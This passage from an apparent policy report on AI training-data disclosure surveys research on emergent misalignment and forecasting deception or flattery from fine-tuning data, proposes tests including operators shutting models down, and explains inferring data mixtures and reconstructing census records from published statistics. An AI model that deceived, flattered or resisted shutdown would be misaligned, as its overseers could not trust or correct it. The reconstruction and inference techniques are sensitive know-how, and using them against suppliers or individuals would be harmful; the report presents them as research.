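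One explanation is that the model already knows how to imitate bad characters, and the flawed examples lead it to play one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this. When the researchers stopped fine-tuning from changing a part of the model associated with such characters, broad misalignment fell 3.6 times as much as when they protected a random part of the same size. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helped predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. Fine-tuning therefore appears to bring out a character the model learned in pretraining. However, Tice and colleagues found that adding aligned examples to pretraining didn't prevent emergent misalignment.

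A domain table would not help predict a model's dispositions and biases, because it would put good and bad financial advice in the same row. Someone who reads the examples can predict them better. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure, such as flattery and deception. They asked forecasters to predict each result using information available before fine-tuning, which included a description of the model and access to the data.

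Each method's score is how often it gave a higher probability to a case in which the failure appeared than to one in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when they read 100 examples and gave a probability. A more structured method scored 0.80 on strong models and datasets that it hadn't encountered before. It used a language model to search the dataset for bad patterns and write a report. A second step then rated how strongly and how broadly the data pushed towards misbehaviour, and a simple formula combined those ratings with how common each failure was and how the model behaved before training on the data.

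The choice of dataset explained more of the variation than the choice of model or the type of failure, which is the best evidence so far that facts about data can predict dispositions. The forecasts came from the examples themselves, though, not from aggregate statistics. Many of the datasets were deliberately flawed, all had about 1,000 examples, and the failures were wrong choices on multiple-choice tests. When the team used its ratings to clean real training conversations, models did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in longer conversations was unclear. The team has not tested the method on pretraining or reinforcement learning.

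### Lineage and post-training

If the origin of synthetic text can matter more than its subject, developers should disclose that origin. For each large synthetic dataset, they could name the model and version that wrote it, how much text it contains, the stage of training that used it, and whether the writing model shares a base with the model trained on the text. They should also say whether they gave the writing model unusual instructions or special training beforehand. Brazilek and Tidmarsh report that their choice of model to write the documents substantially affected the result.

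The European form already covers the names of models that generated synthetic data, but not the amounts. An inventory of documents can also miss a common way of training one model from another, in which the student generates the text and the teacher only supplies its probabilities for each next token, so there is no teacher's text to list. Tang and colleagues found that this method passed on preferences more consistently than training on numbers the teacher generated, and that a few hundred distinct pieces of text produced about 90 percent of the effect of 20,000. A lineage disclosure should therefore include every model that generated, scored or graded training material.

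An analyst can't tell from a student's lineage which trait it has picked up. Tang and colleagues changed the wording and position of statements in a teacher's own training documents and found that this changed how much bias the teacher passed on, even when the teacher was about as biased as before. Naming the teacher is still valuable because, if researchers later discover a fault in a widely used teacher, they will know which other models to test first.

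Facts about post-training are the other strong candidate for disclosure. In the experiments above, post-training reversed the expected effect of misaligned examples, removed a model's concern for animals, and determined whether values from pretraining appeared in the finished assistant. Developers could publish the purpose and size of each post-training dataset, the share of examples about deception or shutdown rather than dangerous requests, and the kinds of behaviour they rewarded. Such figures can matter in practice, as when Anthropic's scans of its automated tasks changed METR's view of a risk.

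An auditor with confidential access could also run a forecasting method like Chen and colleagues' on the post-training data, then publish the ratings without the examples. For now, this would be an extra check, because the method is too new for a regulator to rely on.

Developers shouldn't publish facts about post-training in place of facts about pretraining. Minder and colleagues' models received identical post-training but ended up with different values, and Islam and Zaman cite this result to argue that documents about later training can't replace an account of pretraining. A few narrow details about pretraining would probably be the most informative about dispositions, such as how much text was written to show AI systems behaving well, at what stage the developer used it, and whether it is written in the assistant's own voice.

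### Experiments that would settle it

To study dispositions, researchers would need to separately vary the amount of text, its message, its timing and the later training. A reasonable design would use aligned and misaligned documents, in three amounts each, added either throughout training or only in midtraining. That makes 12 combinations, or 36 models with three random seeds for each. Every model could go through two kinds of post-training, including reinforcement learning, without repeating the pretraining.

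Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chip-hours for each model. Half of the 36 models could start from a shared baseline model for their seed and add only midtraining, so pretraining and midtraining all 36 would take about 450,000 chip-hours. That is a lot for a university but little for a leading developer. If the same share kept producing different behaviour under different schedules and post-training, developers could leave that share out of their disclosures unless they also disclosed the schedule and post-training.

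Testing whether the political lean of training data predicts a model's positions also requires an experiment, because ordinary datasets are too alike. Researchers could hold the total amount of political text constant and train models on versions of a dataset with left-leaning and right-leaning documents in ratios of 3:1, 1:1, and 1:3. They would give each model the same post-training and test it in several languages. If the models' positions hardly changed, analysts would learn little from a published ratio. Researchers could similarly restore the minority-related text that a filter had removed and measure whether the model treated members of those groups differently.

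The results would then have to hold for real products. The forecasting contest suggested for virology would work here too. One group of analysts would get the share of training data on each topic, another would get facts about the model's lineage and post-training, and a third would get only the test results of the developer's previous model. Each group would predict how the new model would behave in long tasks with tools, including some in which an operator tries to shut it down. The third group would be hard to beat, since a new model often behaves much like the last one.

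## What a competitor would learn

Publishing a data table harms a developer only to the extent that rivals learn something from it that they couldn't have learned by running their own experiments or studying the developer's released model. Experiments on data mixtures help test xAI's claim that its data blend is valuable.

### The cost of finding a good mixture

DoReMi, a method from 2023, started much of the current work on choosing data mixtures automatically. It trains a small reference model, then a small proxy model, giving the proxy more of the text it predicts worst relative to the reference. The developer then trains the full-size model on the resulting mixture. *CHAMELEON* (Xie, Tonin and Cevher, 2025) reports that DoReMi took 7.4 hours of chip time to find the mixture for a model with 684 million parameters, compared with 56 hours to train the model itself. The paper's own method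 took 0.8 hours and produced a better model.

In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) tested the search method used to choose Olmo 3's data mixture. The method relies on training many tiny models on different mixtures. Mixtures ranked in much the same order when tested on models with at least 15 million parameters as on models with 1 billion. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the best mixture needed only a third as many training steps to match one trained on every source in proportion to the source's size.

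Keeping the source of a threefold saving secret may offer little protection, because a rival can run the same search. Training compute is roughly proportional to a model's parameters multiplied by its training tokens. A search with 120 proxy models, each with 30 million parameters and 3 billion tokens, would therefore use about 0.03 percent as much compute as pretraining the smaller Olmo 3 model, which has 7 billion parameters.

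Leading developers probably spend far more on the search. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) reports that many teams use mid-sized proxy models, and that tiny ones tend to give misleading results on mathematics and code. A hundred trial runs, each training a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, would take about a quarter of the compute needed to pretrain that Olmo 3 model.

The quality of the search matters as well as its cost. Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026), in *LinMix*, argue that earlier methods try blends too close to the natural proportions, so the trial models' scores barely differ. Their method gives each domain either its maximum allowed share or almost always nothing, which makes the effect of each domain easier to see. They trained models with 4 billion parameters on mixtures that different methods had tuned for each of three tests:

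| Source of the mixture | Common sense (HellaSwag) | Programming (MBPP) | Mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 63.2% | 30.4% | 21.4% |
| RegMix, an earlier method | 65.9% | 30.4% | 13.5% |
| Olmix | 66.7% | 30.2% | 29.4% |
| LinMix | 69.6% | 44.4% | 33.7% |

Each score comes from a single training run, but the gap on programming is large. A rival that had the same data but used Olmix would have gained 14 points by seeing the LinMix mixture. It could also have gained them by reading the LinMix paper and running the search itself. So a mixture is worth keeping secret mainly when the developer's search method is much better than the published ones, or when the search is too expensive for rivals to repeat.

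### Copying a mixture onto other data

The best share for a data source depends on how much of it a developer has, and a rival has its own data. If a developer owns 200 billion tokens of good mathematical text and gives it 10 percent of a 6-trillion-token run, the model reads that text three times. A rival with only 30 billion tokens that copied the 10 percent would have its model read the text 20 times. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that about four passes over the same text are as good as fresh text, and that further passes help less.

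Zhou and colleagues showed that the best data mix for one training run can be badly wrong for another. They looked for the best mix of a small set of good Wikipedia articles and a large web dataset for a model with 1.17 billion parameters. The best mix from a run one-sixteenth as long had a share of web text that was wrong by 85 percentage points. The error fell to 10 points when they also shrank the Wikipedia set so that the short run repeated it as often as the long one would. They compared short runs with long ones, but a rival that copied the mix with a smaller archive would face the same problem.

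A competitor can therefore copy a share much more easily when the developer also publishes how often it repeated the text in training. An analyst needs that number for a virology row to judge what the model might have learned, but the developer has good reason to withhold it for code and mathematics.

Differences in model size seem to matter less, though the evidence is mixed. *Domain2Vec* (2025) reports that the ranking of mixtures hardly changed between models with 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters. In *MergeMix* (2026), a midtraining mixture found with an 8-billion-parameter model beat a hand-tuned one on a model twice that size. But *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) found that larger models do best with more factual text and less mathematics and code.

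How much a rival learns also depends on its aims. The *Domain2Vec* rankings varied a lot with the text used to judge the models. When Baniecki and colleagues tuned a mixture for HellaSwag, a test about everyday situations, four web topics got the maximum share: health, home and hobbies, food and dining, and adult content. A company building a coding assistant would learn little from that mixture.

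A shortcut in *Olmix* gives the strongest reason to expect harm. When the Olmo team adds or changes a dataset, it can keep the old ratios among the unaffected datasets and search only for the new shares. Over five such updates, this achieved 95 percent of the improvement from a full search with 74 percent fewer trial runs. Because developers draw on much the same public web, a rival might try the same shortcut by copying a competitor's ratios for web topics and using its own trial runs for its private data. Differences in filtering would make the copied ratios less suitable, and none of these experiments tested a mixture on another company's data.

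### What a tokenizer reveals

Rivals can already infer some of a model's training data mixture from its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Companies often publish the tokenizer, even for closed models, so that customers can estimate their bills. To build a tokenizer, a developer starts with single bytes, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a sample of text, and merges that pair into a new token. The developer repeats this many thousands of times and keeps the merges in the order they were made.

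Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, realised that this order contains information about the sample. Suppose that one pair occurs 50 times per thousand words in English and 10 times in code, while another occurs 20 times in English and 60 times in code. If the tokenizer merged the first pair earlier, it must have been more common overall. With *e* as the English share, that means

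50e + 10(1 − e) > 20e + 60(1 − e)

so English made up more than 62.5 percent of the sample. Other merges set upper limits. Hayase and colleagues combine thousands of these inequalities and find the shares that violate them least.

The method was very accurate on tokenizers the researchers had trained themselves. The typical error was about 0.02 percentage points for mixtures of five languages, and about 1.3 points for mixtures of five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages. Languages are easier to tell apart because their common letter pairs differ more. The method also needs sample text that resembles the developer's. In a test with ten languages, using Wikipedia to analyse tokenizers built from general web text raised the typical error from about 0.015 points to 1.7 points.

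Hayase and colleagues estimated that code made up 63 percent of the tokenizer training sample for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 58 percent for Anthropic's early Claude models. They estimated that the share of languages other than English rose from 3 percent for GPT-3.5 to 39 percent for GPT-4o.

However, a developer can build its tokenizer from different text than it trains the model on. Hayase and colleagues estimated that books made up 23 percent of the sample for the first Llama tokenizer, while Meta reported 4.5 percent for the model's training data. Meta took the first 100,000 merges of Llama 3's tokenizer from GPT-3.5's, so those merges reveal nothing about Meta's data. A company can also stop publishing its tokenizer, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.

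### What generated text reveals

A rival can also estimate a model's training data mixture from the text it generates. *LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier on sample documents from each domain, then prompts the model with neutral openings and classifies the output. If 10 percent of a model's outputs are code, code probably made up roughly 10 percent of its training data.

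The classifier makes mistakes, so Luo and colleagues correct for them. They run it on documents whose domain they know and record how often it confuses each domain with each other one, in a table called a confusion matrix. Suppose it labels 90 percent of web pages correctly but mistakes 20 percent of code for web pages. If the true web share is *w*, the classifier will report

0.9w + 0.2(1 − w)

A reported web share of 76 percent therefore means a true share of 80 percent. With more domains there are more equations, and the method finds the shares that best fit them, requiring that no share be negative and that the shares total 100 percent.

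Luo and colleagues score each estimate by overlap accuracy, which is 100 percent minus half the sum of the errors in all the shares:

| Models | Number of domains | Overlap accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, Llama 1 (two sizes) | 6 | 94 to 95% |
| Amber | 6 | 79% |
| GPT-Neo, Pythia (two sizes) | 17 | 62 to 66% |
| StarCoder | 87 programming languages | 30% |

Accuracy falls as the domains become more alike, because the classifier can't reliably distinguish similar ones, such as C and C++. Even with few domains, a bad choice of categories can make the estimate much less accurate. When Luo and colleagues listed C4 separately from Common Crawl, the archive it comes from, accuracy for the smaller Llama model fell from 95 to 42 percent.

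The high scores for six domains are less impressive than they look, because most models train mainly on web text and any estimate that is mostly web text will score well. Luo and colleagues finalized their method on earlier Olmo models and then tested it on Olmo 3. Their categories don't exactly match Olmo 3's sources, and they apparently count its academic PDFs as books.

| Domain | Olmo 3's true share | Estimate from its text | Share in OLMo-1B |
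|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 76.9% | 75.4% | 81.1% |
| Code | 7.1% | 12.4% | 13.4% |
| Wikipedia | 0.04% | 8.3% | 0.1% |
| Books | 12.6% | 3.4% | 0.2% |
| Scientific papers from ArXiv | 0.8% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Stack Exchange | 2.6% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| Overlap accuracy | | 86.4% | 87.6% |

A rival that guessed, without examining Olmo 3, that its mixture was the same as OLMo-1B's would have been slightly more accurate than the method. Both that guess and the method's estimate missed Olmo 3's most distinctive feature, its large share of academic PDFs. Luo and colleagues found a similar weakness when they trained small models on their own mixtures. Accuracy was 88 percent for a mixture heavy in web text but only 50 percent for one heavy in books. The unusual choices that a developer would most want to hide may be the hardest to infer.

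This work also provides little evidence about closed assistants. The benchmark models are open and mostly several years old, and anyone using the method has to know the possible domains in advance. Luo and colleagues warn that extensive post-training may change what a model writes so much that its answers no longer reflect its pretraining mixture. Prompts alone can have that effect. Asking OLMo-1B for explanatory text instead of using neutral openings lowered accuracy from 94 to 23 percent.

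### Inferring what a fine-tuned model saw

Developers that publish a model's weights both before and after fine-tuning give rivals more evidence about the fine-tuning data. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, blend the two sets of weights to create a series of intermediate models. For each one, they test which kinds of example would push the model towards the finished version, on the theory that those kinds were common in the fine-tuning data. They then use a small neural network, trained on known mixtures, to estimate each kind's share of the data from the results.

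On BERT, a language model from 2018, the estimated shares were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 15.4 points for guessing equal shares. On GPT-2 the error was 10.4 points, only a third lower than guessing. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the experiments used at most ten categories. The method also needs samples from the same source as the fine-tuning data, which a rival might not have, and it can't work on a closed model.

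Property inference needs less access. It estimates one fact about a dataset, such as the share of patients who are women, by asking the model to produce similar text and counting. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on conversations between doctors and patients. When Llama 3 was trained to write both sides of the conversation, the estimated share of women was off by about 1 percentage point. When it was trained to write only the doctor's answers, as is common for assistants, the error ranged from 6 to 24 points. A stronger attack, which trains dozens of similar models and compares their word frequencies, narrowed that range to 7 to 11 points.

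This threatens data suppliers as well as developers. A hospital might license its records on condition that nobody learns how many of its patients have a certain illness, but a model trained on those records could reveal the number.

Developers can reduce the risk with further training. In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026), the same group rewarded a model for writing about women and men equally often, whatever the true ratio in its data. On the medical conversations, the simpler attack's error rose from 3.5 to 13.6 points, about the same error as always guessing 50 percent. The stronger attack still did better than guessing, with an error of 8.2 points. The model answered medical questions as well as before.

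The group trained the model specifically to hide the ratio, so ordinary safety training may not have this effect. But the result shows that a developer could deliberately mislead auditors and anyone else who checks its disclosures by sampling the model's output.

### Coarse shares and fine shares

These results suggest that a developer could publish broad shares without giving rivals much, but should be careful with detailed ones. Rivals can often guess the broad shares fairly well from open models' recipes, but current methods recover detailed shares poorly. A detailed mixture also takes more compute to find. The LinMix search over 288 combinations of web topic and format used eight times as much compute as its search over 24 topics.

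Baniecki and colleagues' results allow a partial test of whether the detail is also worth more. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on the best mixture from each search:

| Test | Natural proportions | Best mixture of 24 topics | Best mixture of 288 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 54% | 56.8% | 61.5% |
| ARC (science questions) | 44% | 51.0% | 51.1% |

On HellaSwag, the 24-topic mixture achieved only about a third of the improvement, so a developer that published it would have kept most of its advantage there. On science questions, the mixture achieved nearly all of the improvement. The comparison is imperfect because the larger search also used larger proxy models, but a table with 24 rows can be detailed enough to reveal most of what a developer has learned.

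Rounding may also protect less than it seems to. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) studied how to divide a budget for labelled data between example conversations and reinforcement learning. The range of nearly best splits carried over between model sizes more reliably than the exact best split, which often changed. If pretraining mixtures behave the same way, a rival would want the range rather than the exact figure that rounding hides.

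The number of rows is an imperfect guide to commercial risk. A table with four to six broad rows probably reveals little that a competent rival couldn't guess, unless the developer has made an unusual choice, such as Olmo 3's use of PDFs. Ratios among 24 web topics could save a rival real work. A narrow virology row should carry little commercial risk, because few companies compete on virology and rivals would learn almost nothing from it about how to balance code against mathematics, though a company that sells models to biologists might reasonably object to disclosing it.

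### Publishing the figures later

A developer could also publish a detailed mixture after switching to another. Mixtures can change a lot between model generations. By Luo and colleagues' count, code made up 13 percent of the training data for OLMo-1B, 2 percent for Olmo 2 and 7 percent for Olmo 3. A rival that copied an old share could easily be copying a choice the developer now considers a mistake.

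Old ratios can still be useful. The Olmo team could reuse most of its ratios through five changes to its datasets, and a rival with similar web text might still find them helpful a year later. Delaying disclosure also doesn't help a supplier whose contract is still in force and who wants its contribution kept secret.

Delaying disclosure harms safety analysis more for some figures than for others. An analyst who wants to know whether a new model understands dangerous biology needs the virology row when the model comes out, but the ratio of web topics can wait. A reasonable rule would have the developer publish the safety rows at release, give auditors the whole table at the same time, and publish the rest when it releases a successor. The rule would also need a fixed deadline, perhaps 18 months, or a developer could keep the remaining rows secret by calling every new model an update.

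Figures published late would still be useful. Researchers could compare an old model's training data with years of evidence about how it behaved, which they need to do to learn which statistics predict behavior. If a newer model was trained on text the old one generated, the old model's data also remains relevant to current products.

### A trial with two developers

The most direct way to measure the secret's value would be to give one developer's mixture to another. Two organisations that already publish their data, such as the Allen Institute and the Swiss AI Initiative, could run this experiment without risking any secrets. Four teams would each try to find the best mixture for the Swiss data. The first would get no help, the second would get a four-row table of Olmo 3's shares, the third would get the shares of all 24 web topics, and the fourth would get those shares plus the number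 of times the Olmo team repeated each topic. The value of each table would be how many fewer trial runs a team needed to reach the same score as the team with no help. Giving another team the mixture of an older Olmo model would show how quickly that value fades.

This would be affordable with models of 1 billion parameters, since Baniecki and colleagues trained 23 of them for one comparison. A leading developer would then need to repeat part of it with larger models, because the mixture that works best may differ for small models.

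A separate contest could measure what rivals can already infer about the training data of closed assistants. A developer would give an auditor the true shares of its training data, and outside teams would estimate them from the tokenizer and the assistant's answers. Another group would guess using only the published recipes of open models. The auditor would announce how close each group came for each row, without revealing the shares. Where the guesses fell within the range the developer proposed to publish, the developer would have little reason to keep that range secret.

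## Whether protected statistics can be reversed

Even if a developer withholds or rounds its most sensitive figures, a rival can combine the others it publishes. A reconstruction attack uses published statistics to work out the records or figures behind them.

Suppose a developer asked four publishers, A, B, C and D, for their archives and wants to hide which ones agreed, so it publishes only counts for groups of three. Two of A, B and C agreed, two of A, B and D, one of A, C and D, and one of B, C and D. No single count reveals any publisher's answer. But each publisher appears in three of the four counts, so a reader can add the counts, divide the sum of 6 by 3, and learn that two publishers agreed in total. Both are among A, B and C, so D refused. Both are also among A, B and D, so C refused, which means A and B agreed.

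### Why small errors don't help much

In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that an office can't prevent this just by making each answer slightly wrong. In their setting, as *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* describes it, every record is a 0 or a 1, an attacker asks how many records in a chosen group are 1s, and each answer is off by at most a fixed amount, E.

In the simplest version of the proof, the attacker has an answer for every possible group and picks any dataset whose counts are all within E of those answers. Some records may really be 1s but appear as 0s in the attacker's dataset. The true count for that group is its full size, and the attacker's count is zero. The published answer is within E of both, so the group can't contain more than 2E records. The same limit applies to 0s listed as 1s, so the attacker is wrong about at most 4E records. With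 1,000 records and answers that are off by at most 5, the attacker gets at least 98 percent of the records right.

Nobody could ask about every group of 1,000 records. But Dinur and Nissim also showed that random questions are enough to reverse the statistics, even with not many more questions than records, if the errors are well below the square root of the number of records, which is 1,000 for a million records.

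*An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) concludes that this result "sounded the death knell" for the methods statistical offices normally use. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) is more cautious and notes that many different datasets can fit the same published figures. Whether a given table can be reversed depends largely on how many figures the office publishes for each value it wants to hide.

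### Rebuilding the 2010 census

The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from its 2010 census, most of them for single blocks, some of which have only one resident. To protect privacy, it swapped some households' records between places and otherwise relied on the tables showing only totals. It considered the individual records much more sensitive, so it released only a 10 percent sample of them and named no area with fewer than 100,000 people.

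*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) tested whether individual records could be reconstructed from the published tables. The team, most of whom had worked at the Census Bureau, took 34 of the 180 sets of tables and wrote each published count as an equation about the residents' block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. They then used standard optimisation software to search for a list of residents in each area that satisfied all the equations.

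One block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents. The tables gave the number of men and women in each age band, the number of Black and White residents, and the ages and sexes within each race. Only one list of 16 people fits these counts. That list includes one man aged 67 to 69, who is White and not Hispanic, so anyone who knew that a man of that age lived there could work out his race from the tables.

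Nationally, 91.9 percent of the reconstructed records matched a real census response on all five facts when the team grouped ages into bands, and 46.6 percent matched when it used exact age. In 70 percent of occupied blocks, home to 97 million people, only one list of records fit the tables. An attacker can identify these blocks from public data alone, and so knows which reconstructions to trust. In an earlier version of the attack, which left out two tables on race, such blocks held only 83 million people.

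The team then tried to attach names to the reconstructed records by matching them on block, sex and age to commercial databases of names and addresses. This let them assign a race and ethnicity to 166 million people, and 41 percent of those assignments were correct. When they used more accurate names and ages from the census itself, they made assignments for 268 million people, and about 78 percent were correct.

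### How much was guesswork

The Bureau had used earlier results of this kind to justify a new protection system for the 2020 census. Critics replied that it had not shown how well an attacker would do by chance. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, found in a simulation that random guessing would have produced most of the matches. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* describes a method that guesses that everyone belongs to the majority race of their block. It calls this a "non-attack" because the Bureau publishes census data so that people can draw such conclusions.

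Muralidhar (2022) objected in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that the Bureau had relied on one reconstruction out of a practically infinite number. In one area of Wyoming, the tables showed 13 Black, non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 29 and the number of each age, but not which block each age belonged to. There were 308,880 ways to assign the ages. Muralidhar made ten reconstructions of all 338 men in that age group and matched each one to a list of names. On average, two reconstructions gave the same name to only 16 percent of the records. He and Josep Domingo-Ferrer later made the same argument.

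Muralidhar's point holds for exact ages, which the Bureau's team got right less than half the time. But his reconstructions differ only in the year of age within a five-year band. An attacker who wants to know someone's race often doesn't need their exact age, because 44 percent of people share their block with no one else of the same sex and age or age band.

Abowd and colleagues answered the objection about chance by adding the missing control, a comparison with two ways of guessing. One always picks the most common race and ethnicity in the block, and the other picks at random in proportion to each group's share of the block's population. They also looked separately at the 3.4 million people most at risk, who differ from most of their neighbours in race or ethnicity, are each the only person of their sex and age band in the block, and live in a block with only one possible reconstruction.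 The table shows how often each method was right when it gave an answer.

| Method | Everyone, commercial data | Everyone, accurate data | People most at risk, accurate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 41.2% | 77.9% | 95.2% |
| Most common in the block | 45.9% | 76.6% | 2.5% |
| Random, in proportion | 39.9% | 66.3% | 20.2% |

The critics were right that, in the national totals, guessing the most common answer beat the reconstruction when commercial data was used. But guessing fails for people who differ from their neighbours, and for them the published tables revealed nearly as much as the confidential records would have. They are only about 1 percent of the population, but they are the people confidentiality rules most need to protect.

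Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023), in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, give the principle behind this comparison. A table breaches a person's confidentiality if it lets an attacker learn something that the same table would not have revealed without that person's record. By this standard, a table showing that a county is 97 percent White does not breach a resident's confidentiality, even if a reader uses it to guess that the resident is White.

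*It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, points out that no outsider is known to have used census data to reveal an identified person's answers. This is only partly reassuring because, as Jarmin and colleagues note, attackers have little reason to report a success and the Census Bureau generally doesn't confirm suspected breaches.

For an AI developer, an unusual supplier or choice of data is the equivalent of the resident who differs from the neighbours. Without seeing any table, a rival can guess that a model trained mostly on web text, but not that a small publisher of veterinary manuals supplied a tenth of the biomedical text.

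### The ban on noise and the 2030 census

For the 2020 census, the Bureau switched to differential privacy, which adds random noise to the counts. Abowd and colleagues applied the new system to the 2010 data and repeated their attack. They also tried swapping more households.

| Protection applied to the 2010 data | Records that match, with age in bands | Right about people most at risk |
|---|---|---|
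| The one used in 2010 | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Swapping 5% of households | 91.1% | 97.4% |
| Swapping 50% of households | 62.6% | 77.9% |
| The 2020 system | 36.6% | 21.8% |

Only the 2020 system reduced the attack's success to about the level of random guessing. Its noise also made the counts for small places less accurate, and people who use those counts complained.

In 2025, the Census Bureau began choosing a method for 2030. Its *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* lists ten candidates for protecting block populations, including withholding cells, rounding, swapping, synthetic data and noise. On 4 June 2026, the government ruled out most of these. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) bans noise from everything the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. It makes coarser figures, such as rounded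 numbers, merged categories and ranges, the preferred method and allows the bureaus to withhold figures only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data, so the Bureau can no longer use its methods from 2010 or 2020.

*An American privacy emergency* (2026), by Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, and other researchers, argued that the order would mean less useful statistics, weaker protection or both. Abowd, formerly the Bureau's chief scientist, said in Connecticut Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) that the Bureau would have to completely redesign its plans for the 2030 data used to draw voting districts, with drastically less detail. Taking questions at a statistics conference in August, the Bureau's leaders said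 they were not discontinuing any data products, according to Hart's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026), but conceded that some data would become impossible to publish, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*.

The argument continued in October at a Harvard panel on the census, where Dwork was among the speakers (Hardy, 2026, *Counted*). The Bureau plans to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and ask for comments.

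The order doesn't apply to AI developers, and it affects business statistics less than the census. The Bureau says it already protects most of its economic indicators by withholding cells, though it must find a new method for County Business Patterns, which counts firms and jobs by place and industry. A developer can also accept coarse figures more easily than the Bureau can, because the Bureau has to publish populations for millions of small places, while a developer's table might have 30 rows.

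That difference in scale also makes individual documents fairly safe. Abowd and colleagues had about 16 independent figures for every resident of the United States, whereas a 30-row table about billions of documents reveals almost nothing about any one of them. Large suppliers are less protected, because a developer may have only ten of them.

### Undoing the invented table

In the invented table, the developer withheld all four inner figures and printed only the totals: 500 billion tokens each of biomedical and legal text, and, across both, 300 billion licensed tokens and 700 billion public ones. Muralidhar's argument favours the developer here, because the totals give only three independent equations for four unknowns.

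But a rival who learns just one of the four missing figures can work out the rest. Suppose a legal publisher tells its shareholders that it supplied the developer with 100 billion tokens and was the only one to license legal text. A rival can subtract 100 from 300 to get the 200 billion tokens of licensed biomedical text, then use the totals for each kind of text to work out both figures for public text.

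An approximate leak also helps the rival. If it knows only that licensed legal text came to between 90 and 120 billion tokens, it can infer that the biomedical figure is between 180 and 210 billion. So a developer deciding whether a table is safe to publish also has to consider what suppliers, courts and journalists might reveal later.

Attacks like this work on real commercial statistics. *A novel reconstruction attack on foreign-trade official statistics* (2022) tested one on Brazil's trade figures. In the city of Ouro Branco alone, the attack identified with certainty 28 transactions worth $24.6 million in total.

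### Comparing one release with the next

A developer that publishes a new table for each model also lets rivals subtract the old table from the new one. Suppose the licensed total rises from 300 to 360 billion tokens, and the developer announced one new licensing deal between the two tables. A rival can then work out that the deal was for 60 billion tokens. If the total for legal text also rose by 60 billion while the biomedical total stayed the same, the rival knows that the new supplier provided legal text. If newspapers reported that the deal's price was $60 million, every other publisher can calculate that the developer paid $1 per thousand tokens.

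Each table could pass every rule for withholding figures and still expose the new supplier, because the licensed total of 360 has several contributors but the change of 60 has only one. Developers should therefore apply those rules to the changes between tables as well as to the tables.

The 60 found by subtraction could be the net result of several changes, since the developer may also have let an old licence lapse, tightened a filter or repeated some text more often. Even so, a rival that sees one announced deal and one jump in the total will have a good idea of the deal's size.

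Rounding can help hide the size of a deal. If the developer rounded both totals to the nearest 50 billion tokens, it would publish 300 billion and 350 billion, and the deal could be anything up to 100 billion. Ranges can reveal more over time. Suppose the developer publishes only whether the licensed total is above or below 350 billion, and a rival knows the size of each new deal. If a deal for 10 billion tokens moves the total into the upper range, the rival can infer that the total was between 340 and 350 billion before the deal. The developer could avoid this by updating the figure less often, so that each change covers several deals.

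### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one contributor, whatever else they know or find out later. The developer picks the published figures partly at random. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one contributor, and any set S of possible results, the method M must satisfy

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

A smaller value of the number ε (epsilon) means a stronger privacy guarantee. Suppose a rival thinks there is an even chance that a certain publisher supplied text. At ε = 0.1, the published figures can raise that estimate to at most 52.5 percent. The limit is 73 percent at ε = 1 and 99.995 percent at ε = 10.

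The usual way to keep this promise for a total is the Laplace mechanism. The developer works out the most that one contributor could add to the total, known as the sensitivity, and calls it Δ. It then adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away evenly on both sides. The scale of the noise is

b = Δ ÷ ε

and b is also the average size of the error. Removing a contributor shifts the total by at most Δ, and a shift of that size changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^(Δ ÷ b), which equals e^ε.

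Everything then depends on whom the developer wants to protect. With ε = 1 and the licensed total of 300 billion tokens, the two obvious choices look like this:

| Contributor protected | Most it can add | Average error | Error as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One document | 100,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 0.00003% |
| One supplier | 150 billion tokens | 150 billion tokens | 50% |

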